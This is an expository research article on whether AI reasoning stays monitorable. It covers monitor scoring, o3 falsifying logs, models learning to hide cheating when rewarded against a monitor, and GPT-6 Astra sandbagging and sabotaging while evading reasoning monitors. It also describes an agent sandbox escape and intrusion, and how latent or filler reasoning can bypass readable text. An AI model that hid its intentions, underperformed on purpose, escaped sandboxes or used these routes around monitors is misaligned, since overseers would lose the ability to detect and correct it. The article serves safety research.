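A developer can start RL from a model that already reasons in clear prose. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples before RL, and Qwen3's developers finetuned it on clean reasoning in two stages. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work suggesting that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If so, starting with readable reasoning should help keep it readable, at least on tasks that the model can nearly do already.

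A consistency reward is easy to compute, but it only measures the proportion of words in the target language. The phrase "vantage illusions overshadow" would earn the full reward because every word is English, while a useful foreign technical term would lower the reward as much as a random foreign word. A KL penalty applies more broadly because it discourages any unlikely wording, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn reasoning that the starting model would rarely produce.

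Readable style can also carry over from earlier models. Anthropic has said that it no longer trains directly on the reasoning of Claude models from version 4.5 on, though these models first learn from the reasoning of older models that did receive such training. Some researchers take Claude's readable reasoning as evidence that a good starting point is enough to keep the text clear. Others point out that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of several recent models to the reward in some training episodes, which may also have kept it clear. Outsiders can't separate these effects without knowing much more about the training.

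Direct pressure on the reasoning text doesn't always make it more readable, as o3's repeated strings show. Even when it does, the text may not express the model's actual reasoning more clearly. A model rewarded for clear prose could write a pleasant explanation while doing the important work in its hidden states.

OpenAI ran into this difficulty with o3. In one test, the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. After RL but before safety training, it falsified the log in 95.2% of attempts, and its reasoning mentioned rewards or oversight in 54.9%. In the released model, these figures fell to 0.7% and 2.7%. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or learned to think about oversight without writing it down.

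## Tests of whether monitors still work

It is easier to test whether a monitor can detect what a model does than to find out what o3 was thinking when it stopped mentioning oversight, because experimenters can independently check a model's actions. The monitor, usually another language model, reads a transcript and answers a question, such as whether the model cheated. The experimenter then compares its answer with the correct one.

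### How researchers score a monitor

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test suite that OpenAI uses. It asks monitors three kinds of question:

- Did something the experimenter changed, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take on a problem that has only a few possible solutions?
- Does the output have a property that the experimenter can measure, such as cheating on a coding task?

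The monitor may read only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of bad attempts that the monitor flags (also called recall) and TNR is the share of good attempts that it leaves alone. The table gives invented results for 1,000 coding attempts, of which 100 involve cheating.

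| Monitor | Cheating attempts flagged (of 100) | Honest attempts flagged (of 900) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50 | 450 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Reads actions only | 60 | 45 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Reads everything | 90 | 90 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| Reads everything, with a stricter threshold | 82 | 9 | 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81 |

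Random flagging can't score above 0.25, so a score near that level means that the monitor has learned almost nothing from the text.

The last two monitors have the same score but would produce very different numbers of false alarms. If one attempt in 1,000 involved cheating, 100,000 attempts would produce about 10,000 false alarms from the first of the two and 1,000 from the stricter one. A company that can investigate only so many alarms would do better to set the false-alarm rate first, say at 1%, and then compare how much cheating each monitor catches at that rate.

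A model given a hint might have reached the hinted answer anyway, so Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the model gives the hinted answer in 15 runs with the hint and 6 without, the hint accounts for about nine of the 15 answers. The score takes this fraction into account.

Chance can produce such a difference even when a hint does nothing, and this once misled the researchers. In a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), the monitorability score seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was losing points for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

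The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to check whether the hint has a clear effect, and the other 12 to compute the score. From about step 600 of that training run, fewer than 10% of the problems passed this check, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps and attribute the drop in the score to noise. This correction doesn't show that monitorability held steady, because a monitor has nothing to detect if the model has stopped sandbagging.

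### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors generally did better when models wrote longer reasoning, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI found the same pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Each point in its comparison is one model at one reasoning-effort setting, so easier questions getting longer reasoning can't explain the trend.

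According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. Developers can then choose the smaller model, which is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

A monitor doesn't need to see every step of a model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. The written reasoning isn't completely faithful to the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Hidden computation therefore matters for monitoring only if it includes something that the monitor needs and can't work out.

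By 2025 there was some evidence that monitors usually had the information they needed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scored several frontier models highly on legibility and coverage, but its method measures how models reason by default and doesn't test whether they could hide something.

### What happens when the monitor's verdict affects the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) monitored what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during its training. The model had found two ways to avoid the tests meant to check its code. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could later use a simple text search to count how many cases the monitors had caught.

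The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. It caught 60% of these cases from actions alone and 95% when it also read the reasoning. The reasoning helped most with the cheat that was harder to spot from actions, where recall rose from 40% to 93%. Precision, the share of alarms that the text search confirmed, was 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it. Both precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the search covered only two kinds.

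The model had no incentive to hide its intentions from the monitor. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues gave a less advanced model such an incentive. It was rewarded only if its code passed the tests and a monitor that read just its reasoning flagged nothing. A comparison model was rewarded just for passing the tests.

At first, the model trained with the added condition wrote more genuine solutions than the comparison model and cheated no more often. As training went on, it still cheated less than the comparison model, but the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. The monitor caught nearly all of the comparison model's cheating because that model's reasoning remained open about it.

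Baker and colleagues attribute this drop to the use of the monitor in the reward. Their explanation does not involve filler, shortening or illegible text. The model wrote reasoning that looked sensible but left out its intention to cheat.

Developers can't rely on stopping the training early unless they can tell when the model begins to hide its cheating. The researchers could tell only because they had a separate way of detecting the cheating. A developer without one would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the model had improved.

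They also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject suspicious attempts, and let the model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted one. With this filter, the comparison model's accepted solutions rarely involved cheating. For the model trained against the monitor, cheating among accepted solutions began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training. The drawback is that midway through training, the comparison model often failed to produce any solution the monitor accepted in 32 tries.

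The cheating in this experiment was simple and needed little planning. Baker and colleagues think complex cheating may be harder to carry out without writing about it, but they expect models to get better at this as they become more capable.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI has committed to not putting direct pressure on the reasoning text of its frontier models. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has used its monitor's alarms to decide which bugs in its training tasks to fix first. This could leave behind the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, though Baker and colleagues had not found evidence of this.

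### How far models can control their reasoning

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could also make that reasoning less informative, even without being trained to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability, which it calls controllability. The test pairs ordinary benchmark questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word.

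In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as working through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time, and no model followed the instructions in more than 15.4% of cases. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then continued to break it.

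Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced this control more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

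Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's results were very different. The table gives the share of instructions that three OpenAI models followed when their reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported scores of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Reasoning length strongly affects these scores, so AISI's scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

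In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else. Its visible reasoning described a sunlit desk and a mug, which looks a lot like filler, and its answer was correct. This shows impressive control over the visible reasoning, but recalling a name takes little reasoning, so the example doesn't show that the words about the desk helped the model compute anything.

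OpenAI has not fully explained the increase. It found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike that of its earlier models. It is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the increase. According to Fortune (2026), even the safety experts who objected to Astra's looped design were mainly worried about the precedent it set for other companies.

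A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase controllability. It also finds that models can do more without written reasoning when the pretrained model predicts text better, and that some changes in architecture increase this ability too. So architecture may still matter for monitoring, even if OpenAI is right that it didn't cause Astra's greater control.

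Both measures are indirect. Following an instruction to write in lowercase is a different skill from carrying out a harmful task without leaving evidence. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

### Astra in ordinary tests

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning. It bases this warning largely on adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. But Astra also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests, where nobody asked it to hide anything.

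Most of that drop comes from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out evidence the monitor needed, or wrote no reasoning at all. At the medium effort setting, it wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed for longer texts.

The gap remained in one set of health questions, where the patient states an opinion that changes how often Astra gives certain answers. Astra's reasoning then presents medical grounds for the answer as if the opinion had played no part. Lewis-Lim et al. saw the same pattern when Qwen3-4B treated its colleagues' view as agreeing with its own.

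Wording also mattered. On coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI considers Astra's wording less legible but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. Much of the difference on short reasoning in this test came from the monitor's threshold for flagging reasoning as suspicious.

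OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is short because the model has less need to write it out and is less inclined to do so. Short reasoning also looks like the result of compression, but OpenAI doesn't say that a length penalty caused it. AISI's results support the claim that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, AISI estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found Astra's style more compressed and some of its phrases unclear, but could generally understand the text. It did not test whether these changes caused monitors to fail.

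Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In two tests, they did better because Astra was more open about what had influenced its final answers, which more often mentioned the hint or opinion. In another, they did better because Astra tried to hide a forbidden side task but hid it less well than Sol. A monitor that read everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

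### Astra when told to avoid detection

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to do something harmful or to underperform, then removed that instruction from the transcript before the monitor read it. The table gives results from simulated tasks in which OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing.

| What Astra did | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that read everything |
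|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong answers on purpose to multiple-choice questions | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
| Did poor work on purpose on coding tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |
| Sabotaged copies of OpenAI's own services | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost none |
| Attacked a target that OpenAI had planted | Missed some | Caught all |

The monitor in the last column was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system in the underperformance rows, and a monitor built for the specific test in the other rows. That may explain part of the difference, but the kind of behaviour probably matters more. Sabotage requires actions that someone can recognise as harmful. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so the reasoning may be the only place where the intention appears. OpenAI says it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

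Sol and Astra both lowered their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to, but the reasoning monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI interprets Astra's result as evidence that Astra has greater control over what its reasoning reveals.

The reasoning monitor sometimes became less effective even when OpenAI did not tell Astra to hide anything. In the test with a planted target, the monitor caught every attack when Astra did not know about the monitor, but substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The same information made no clear difference on the multiple-choice questions.

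Even the monitor's good results call for some caution, because OpenAI mostly reports recall and designed the sabotage monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Such a monitor could raise too many false alarms to be usable on a company's everyday traffic. OpenAI's actual monitoring system did less well on the sabotage tasks, where Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert, which pages the security team.

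When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Astra did not seem able to become more monitorable on request. A misaligned model therefore might not be able to inflate its monitorability score in a test, but it could reason normally during the test and reveal less once deployed.

Later reports also suggest that monitoring is getting harder. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors "in some tests". Thezvi adds that monitors could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts when they saw both reasoning and actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Neither source offers evidence that filler is the reason.

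### Short calculations and long plans

For the test most relevant to filler, OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra could not solve without written reasoning and that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. OpenAI then asked Astra and Sol to solve them secretly while working on an unrelated programming task, and to hide the numerical answer in their code.

Neither Sol nor Astra managed to hide its problem-solving inside ordinary text. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when it worked on them openly. Astra could solve these, but a monitor that read everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning this way.

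The monitor had an advantage because its instructions told it to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a monitor in everyday use would not be told what kind of hidden task to look for. Still, the result differed from that on the multiple-choice questions, where Astra could hide a decision to answer wrongly. That decision takes almost no reasoning, while the calculation Astra failed to hide took thousands of tokens.

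Filler could increase how much a model can work out without writing it down. A row of dots helped DeepSeek V3 solve more problems with four small sums, and a monitor that reads only text would miss those sums. That would usually not matter, just as the monitor doesn't need to see 2 × 2 = 4. In a long plan, however, dots can't carry forward what the model finds along the way, so the model has to write those results down, get them from its tools or work them out again.

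Tools are an important exception for anyone who monitors only the reasoning. An agent that looks up a password doesn't have to write it in its reasoning, because the tool's output is already in the context. A model that can do a lot in each forward pass might therefore carry out a long plan as a series of short decisions with very little written reasoning. Its actions would still be visible, which is why monitors that read everything did so much better in the sabotage tests.

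OpenAI's replay of a real incident gives some support to this. In 2026 a group of its agents escaped a sandbox and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

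OpenAI built that system after the incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. The system also combines several layers, including probes of the model's hidden states, and the account doesn't show how much the reasoning text contributed.

None of OpenAI's tests compares a model's ability to avoid detection with and without filler. In the closest experiment, Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden rule in modular arithmetic. A better test would give a model a harmful side task that it can almost complete without written reasoning, and then add filler dots. If the model began to succeed and the monitor's recall fell, filler would be a practical problem for tasks of that size. The experimenters could then lengthen the task, one dependent step at a time, to find where the dots stop helping.

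## Comparison with models that reason in hidden vectors

A model that can emit only dots should fail at a task with enough dependent steps, because the dots carry no intermediate results back to its first layer. Latent designs feed hidden vectors back to that layer, so they can reason at length with less text, and sometimes with none.

### Three ways to pass a vector on

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, reasons without emitting tokens. For a number of steps, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and then it writes its answer in words.

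A looped transformer still emits tokens, but it runs some or all of its layers several times for each one. If $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $R$ times, each token's computation passes through $L_{\text{fixed}} + R \cdot L_{\text{loop}}$ layers. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers.

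Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that a looped model can still write out its reasoning, because extra loops only add computation before each token, as extra layers do. Ouro's looped models, for example, write thousands of tokens on hard problems. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but this is wrong as a general description. A model that does more computation before each token may need fewer tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model. Kahn also reports that looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives developers a commercial reason to use loops.

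The full-bandwidth transformer sends back both a token and a vector. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, compute the next input as

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the top hidden state at the previous position, $e_t$ is the vector for the token just sampled, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The token thus works like a row of dials that turn parts of the hidden state up or down.

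If a full-bandwidth transformer computes the number 77 at layer 50 and the top hidden state still contains it, the next position can use it from the first layer instead of only from layer 51 upwards.

This adds less than 1% to the computation per token, but it makes training harder. A transformer normally learns from every position in a text at once, which it couldn't do if each position had to wait for the vector from the one before. Wang, Cai and colleagues therefore run the network over the same text two or three times. After the first run, each position receives the vector that the previous position produced in the run before. With one or two runs per batch, a model with a billion parameters became unstable when it passed vectors on for more steps than it had trained on. Using three runs in 3% of batches kept it stable for at least 30 steps.

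The resulting models match or come close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and sometimes write shorter reasoning. The models tested are small, so it is unclear how much the method would help a frontier model. A monitor would still see ordinary text from such a model, but that text would be only part of the information passed from one step to the next.

### The longest stretch without readable text

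Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth to compare these designs with dots and codes. They treat everything the system does on a prompt as one circuit and mark some points as interpretable, such as the prompt and each sampled word. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point.

Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding 1,024 numbers therefore takes ten steps, because each round of pairwise addition halves the number of values left.

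One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies the activation function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

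The total is 9. A layer's width affects the depth only through the rounds of addition, so the depth grows slowly with width and quickly with the number of layers.

Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size. Without that limit, a giant table of every input and output would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so the published depths are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that computes these bounds in seconds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the program's bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand.

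Depth is a property of the function a model computes, not of how software runs it, so a recurrent model can be fairly shallow. Mamba normally passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, but it can also be computed in parallel, with extra depth that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. No such parallel calculation is known for a long Coconut chain.

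If a model has a store of hidden vectors that persists across conversations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't bound the depth of its computation from the model's size and the length of the text. The model could read a vector, work on it and write it back any number of times.

### What dots add to Gemma

For Gemma 3 27B with $T$ tokens of context, the hand-calculated bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

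Of the network's 62 layers, 52 use attention over a limited window, and each adds 185 to the depth. The other ten use attention over the whole context. Each adds $165 + 2\log_2 T$, because it sums over all $T$ positions twice, first to normalise the attention weights and then to combine the vectors. Converting tokens to vectors and producing the output add another 52.

With 1,024 tokens of context, the bound on depth is 11,522. Adding 1,024 dots doubles the context but raises the bound by less than 0.2%, to 11,542. Each of the ten layers computes two sums, and each sum needs one more round of addition, which accounts for the extra 20.

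Now suppose the model samples 1,024 tokens in an unreadable code, each depending on the ones before. If none of them counts as interpretable, the longest path can run through a full pass for every token, and the bound becomes about 11.8 million, roughly a thousand times as large.

The result for dots also holds when the model samples them itself, because an equivalent circuit can have them all filled in from the start.

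Dots may still help with multi-step problems, as they did when DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations. A network that would otherwise use six layers for one step may do it in three if it can spread the work over more positions, which leaves more layers for the remaining steps.

### How much a step can carry

Depth measures how long a hidden computation can run, but not how much information it can carry from one step to the next. In a model with a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens and hidden states of 7,000 16-bit numbers, one token can distinguish 129,000 cases, or about 17 bits. A hidden state takes up 7,000 × 16 = 112,000 bits, so writing it out in full would take about 6,600 tokens.

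These figures are upper limits, and a trained model may use much less of either channel. If a model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, the choice between them carries less than a tenth of a bit on average. That choice is also partly random, because the software samples the token. The network may respond almost identically to many slightly different vectors, so most of the 112,000 bits in a vector may make no difference.

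Anyone with the weights could recompute every Coconut vector from the question, and every full-bandwidth vector from the question and the sampled tokens, so the vectors don't add facts that are missing from the text. They save the network from repeating earlier work, which would take as many sequential passes as the original computation did.

Wang, Cai and colleagues say that their full-bandwidth transformer adds no depth to text generation, apart from constant factors, while Sheffield and colleagues list it among the designs that greatly increase opaque depth. Both are right, because the first claim is about total depth and the second is about depth that bypasses readable tokens. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential passes with either an ordinary or a full-bandwidth transformer. In the ordinary one, every path from one pass to the first layer of the next goes through a readable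 token, but in the full-bandwidth one a path can avoid the tokens for all 1,000 passes.

### A line between words and codes

Any figure for opaque depth depends on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone, or considering what training optimised the points for.

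Sheffield and colleagues, of Redwood Research, turn the second approach into a rule. They call a point natural-language-rooted if it passes three tests:

1. **It started from human material.** The model first learned to produce output at this point by imitating things people can understand, such as text, code or images. Imitating another language model also counts, even if that model's reasoning has become garbled.
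2. **Its set of possible outputs has not grown.** Virtually every token it can emit got its meaning from that early training or has a simple meaning of its own, such as a marker for padding or for the start of thinking.
3. **Nobody has changed what kind of data the tokens represent.** A developer could, for instance, train a model to encode its hidden vectors as paragraphs of English and decode them at the next step. The output would look like prose but work like Coconut.

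They also forbid developers from training the model by passing gradients back through the tokens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient starts at the sampled token and doesn't flow back into it from later passes. If it did, training could adjust the token as if it were a hidden vector, in whatever direction made it more useful to the next pass.

The resulting measure is natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, or NLS depth. It uses more powerful gates than the original definition, so it gives lower figures. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the original definition. Figures for different models are comparable only if they were calculated by the same method.

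Text that reinforcement learning has garbled passes all three tests. For example, the word "watchers" in o3's reasoning began as English, o3's developers added no new symbols for it, and nobody intended it to stand for another kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues want such text to pass, because a developer can then work out a model's NLS depth before training it. Training that teaches a model to do several written steps in one pass doesn't raise NLS depth either, since it doesn't make the pass itself deeper.

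Abstract tokens fail the second test because their only meaning comes from training. A string of 128 abstract tokens multiplies the depth of a single pass by about 128, as 128 Coconut vectors would. But the string can carry at most 768 bits, while the vectors in the example above could carry over 14 million bits.

Sheffield and colleagues consider a different rule that would limit only the number of bits per step. Abstract tokens would then count as interpretable even if nobody could read the code they form. They think this might be tolerable in practice, because designs like Coconut may begin to outperform written reasoning at a smaller training scale than abstract tokens do.

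Their appendix of worked cases doesn't cover filler or pause tokens. Dots pass easily because they are ordinary text. A pause token is a new symbol, but it probably passes too, because it has one simple function, much like the padding marker that the second test allows. Whether these tokens pass hardly affects the depth, because a symbol that never varies carries no result back to the first layer.

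The two groups disagree about token superpositions, in which the model feeds back a weighted mixture of all the tokens it might have chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these as interpretable because they consist of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues reject them because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. A chain of 1,000 mixtures therefore has the depth of one pass by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account and 1,000 passes by Sheffield and colleagues'.

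### Should unreadable English count as readable?

The best argument for the Redwood line is that a developer can apply it before training, by working out NLS depth from the planned design while changes are still cheap. Measuring how well monitors work requires a finished model, so the company has already paid for the training when the results arrive. It also requires choosing tasks and judging how hard to push the model to hide things.

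Companies could also publish a clear rule. Redwood Research proposes that they state which designs could greatly increase latent reasoning, using opaque serial depth as the baseline measure, what evidence would convince them that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they trade performance against monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Kahn quotes, wants an industry standard on this and says it needs "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

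The rule does not depend on whether anyone can read the text, though. Suppose one model reasons in 1,000 English words whose meanings have drifted beyond recognition, and another in 1,000 abstract tokens. A monitor might learn equally little from both, but the first has the NLS depth of one pass and the second has that of 1,000 passes. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stricter definition, tokens that heavy reinforcement learning had made uninterpretable would no longer divide the computation into short stretches.

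Sheffield and colleagues raise this problem themselves and consider requiring the text to stay legible, but they tentatively lean against such a requirement. A developer who needed a low score would have a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest. Baker and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded a model for passing a monitor, is a good reason to take this risk seriously. The developer also couldn't know the score until training was over.

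A paraphrase test avoids some of this. The experimenter rewrites the reasoning in other words with the same ordinary meaning and checks whether the model still succeeds. If the model depends on a private meaning, rewriting should destroy that meaning. The experimenter has to paraphrase often, because otherwise the model could reason privately for a while and then state its conclusion in plain words. Rewriting can also hurt performance when there is no private meaning, for example by dropping words that express doubt. The test also requires a trained model, so it can't replace a rule that developers apply before training.

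The line seems right for deciding what to build, but not for judging a transcript. For 1,024 garbled tokens from Gemma 3 27B, the original method gives a depth of about 11,500 if the words still count as interpretable and about 11.8 million if they don't. The architecture alone doesn't determine which figure applies, so a developer who reports a low NLS depth should also report legibility.

### Running the same model through more loops

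The Ouro models offer a fairly clean test of whether extra depth makes a model harder to monitor. ByteDance built these small models so that an experimenter can change the number of loops without retraining. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters using the default four loops, then six and eight.

The evaluation used eight kinds of task. In five, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether the model acknowledged relying on this information. The score was adjusted for how often the information made a difference.

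Some prompts also told the model to hide the influence. The table gives the smaller model's results with those prompts on the three tasks where its scores clearly fell.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the same three tasks showed similar declines when the prompt warned the model about a monitor, while scores on the other five stayed roughly level. Two of those five also supplied the answer as a guess, so the type of task doesn't explain the difference. Task difficulty doesn't explain it either.

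In one logic puzzle, the model's chain of thought mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops. With six loops, it mentioned the guess six times and treated it as a check on its own work. With eight loops, the model gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

The extra loops don't seem to have replaced written reasoning, because the text didn't get shorter. On logic tasks, when told to hide the influence, the smaller model wrote about 10,300 tokens with four loops and 10,600 with eight. Across all tasks, both models and both kinds of concealment prompt, neither changes in length nor changes in accuracy correlated significantly with changes in the score. With more loops, the model seems to have written just as much but left out what influenced its answer, much as GPT-6 Astra gave medical reasons for an answer that a patient's opinion had influenced.

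That may be better control over the text, but it could also be a side effect of running the model at twice its default depth. The logic set has only 50 questions, and the researchers dropped those where the guess made no difference. These tasks also don't test whether the model can carry out a long plan in hidden vectors, which is much harder than leaving out a single influence.

The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six models that don't loop. When told to hide the influence, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 78.8% on average, and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. The comparison is weak evidence because the models also differ in training data and many other ways, but two loops evidently didn't make this model unusually hard to monitor. Results may be worse for deeper recurrence, since Kuhn and colleagues, whose post the Ouro researchers cite, report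 that deeply recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

### OpenAI's statement about depth

Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responding to reports that GPT-6 Astra uses loops. He said the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If he counted depth between readable tokens, this rules out a design like Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer running for thousands of steps, because it would be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4. It doesn't rule out loops, since a 60-layer network run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer one.

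OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki doesn't explain in the quoted sentence how he counted. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They project that NLS depth would double only every three to four years if ordinary transformers continued to scale.

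Going from four loops to eight also roughly doubles a model's depth, and on some tasks this made Ouro much harder to monitor. Ouro is much smaller than Astra, so this doesn't show that depth caused Astra's decline in monitorability. But it does suggest that a difference in depth "within a factor of two" could still matter.

Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to the decline. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder mainly for other reasons. Outsiders can't decide between these views without knowing the architecture.

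NLS depth can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high, largely because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of normalisation steps, adding 12,200 to the total. Each series works on 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

Counting layers can understate the opaque depth of a looped model. Normally, a position in its first loop can't read what earlier positions computed in their last loop. Some designs save memory by sharing stored vectors between loops, which makes this possible. Results from the last loop can then feed into the first loop at every new token without passing through the text, so the opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

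### Reading the vectors

If researchers could reliably translate hidden vectors, a latent chain of thought might be no worse than one written in a foreign language. The vectors are easy to store, since 1,000 of them at 112,000 bits each take up about 14 megabytes.

Results on filler dots give some reason to hope that hidden vectors can be read, since Brauer and colleagues recovered most of the intermediate numbers and names from the hidden states at the dots. But those states came from ordinary transformers, which have to turn their top layer into words at every position. Training can shape a Coconut vector solely to help the next step. A full-bandwidth transformer is somewhere in between. Its top hidden state has to yield the next token, so the output layer can read part of it, but the rest can hold other information.

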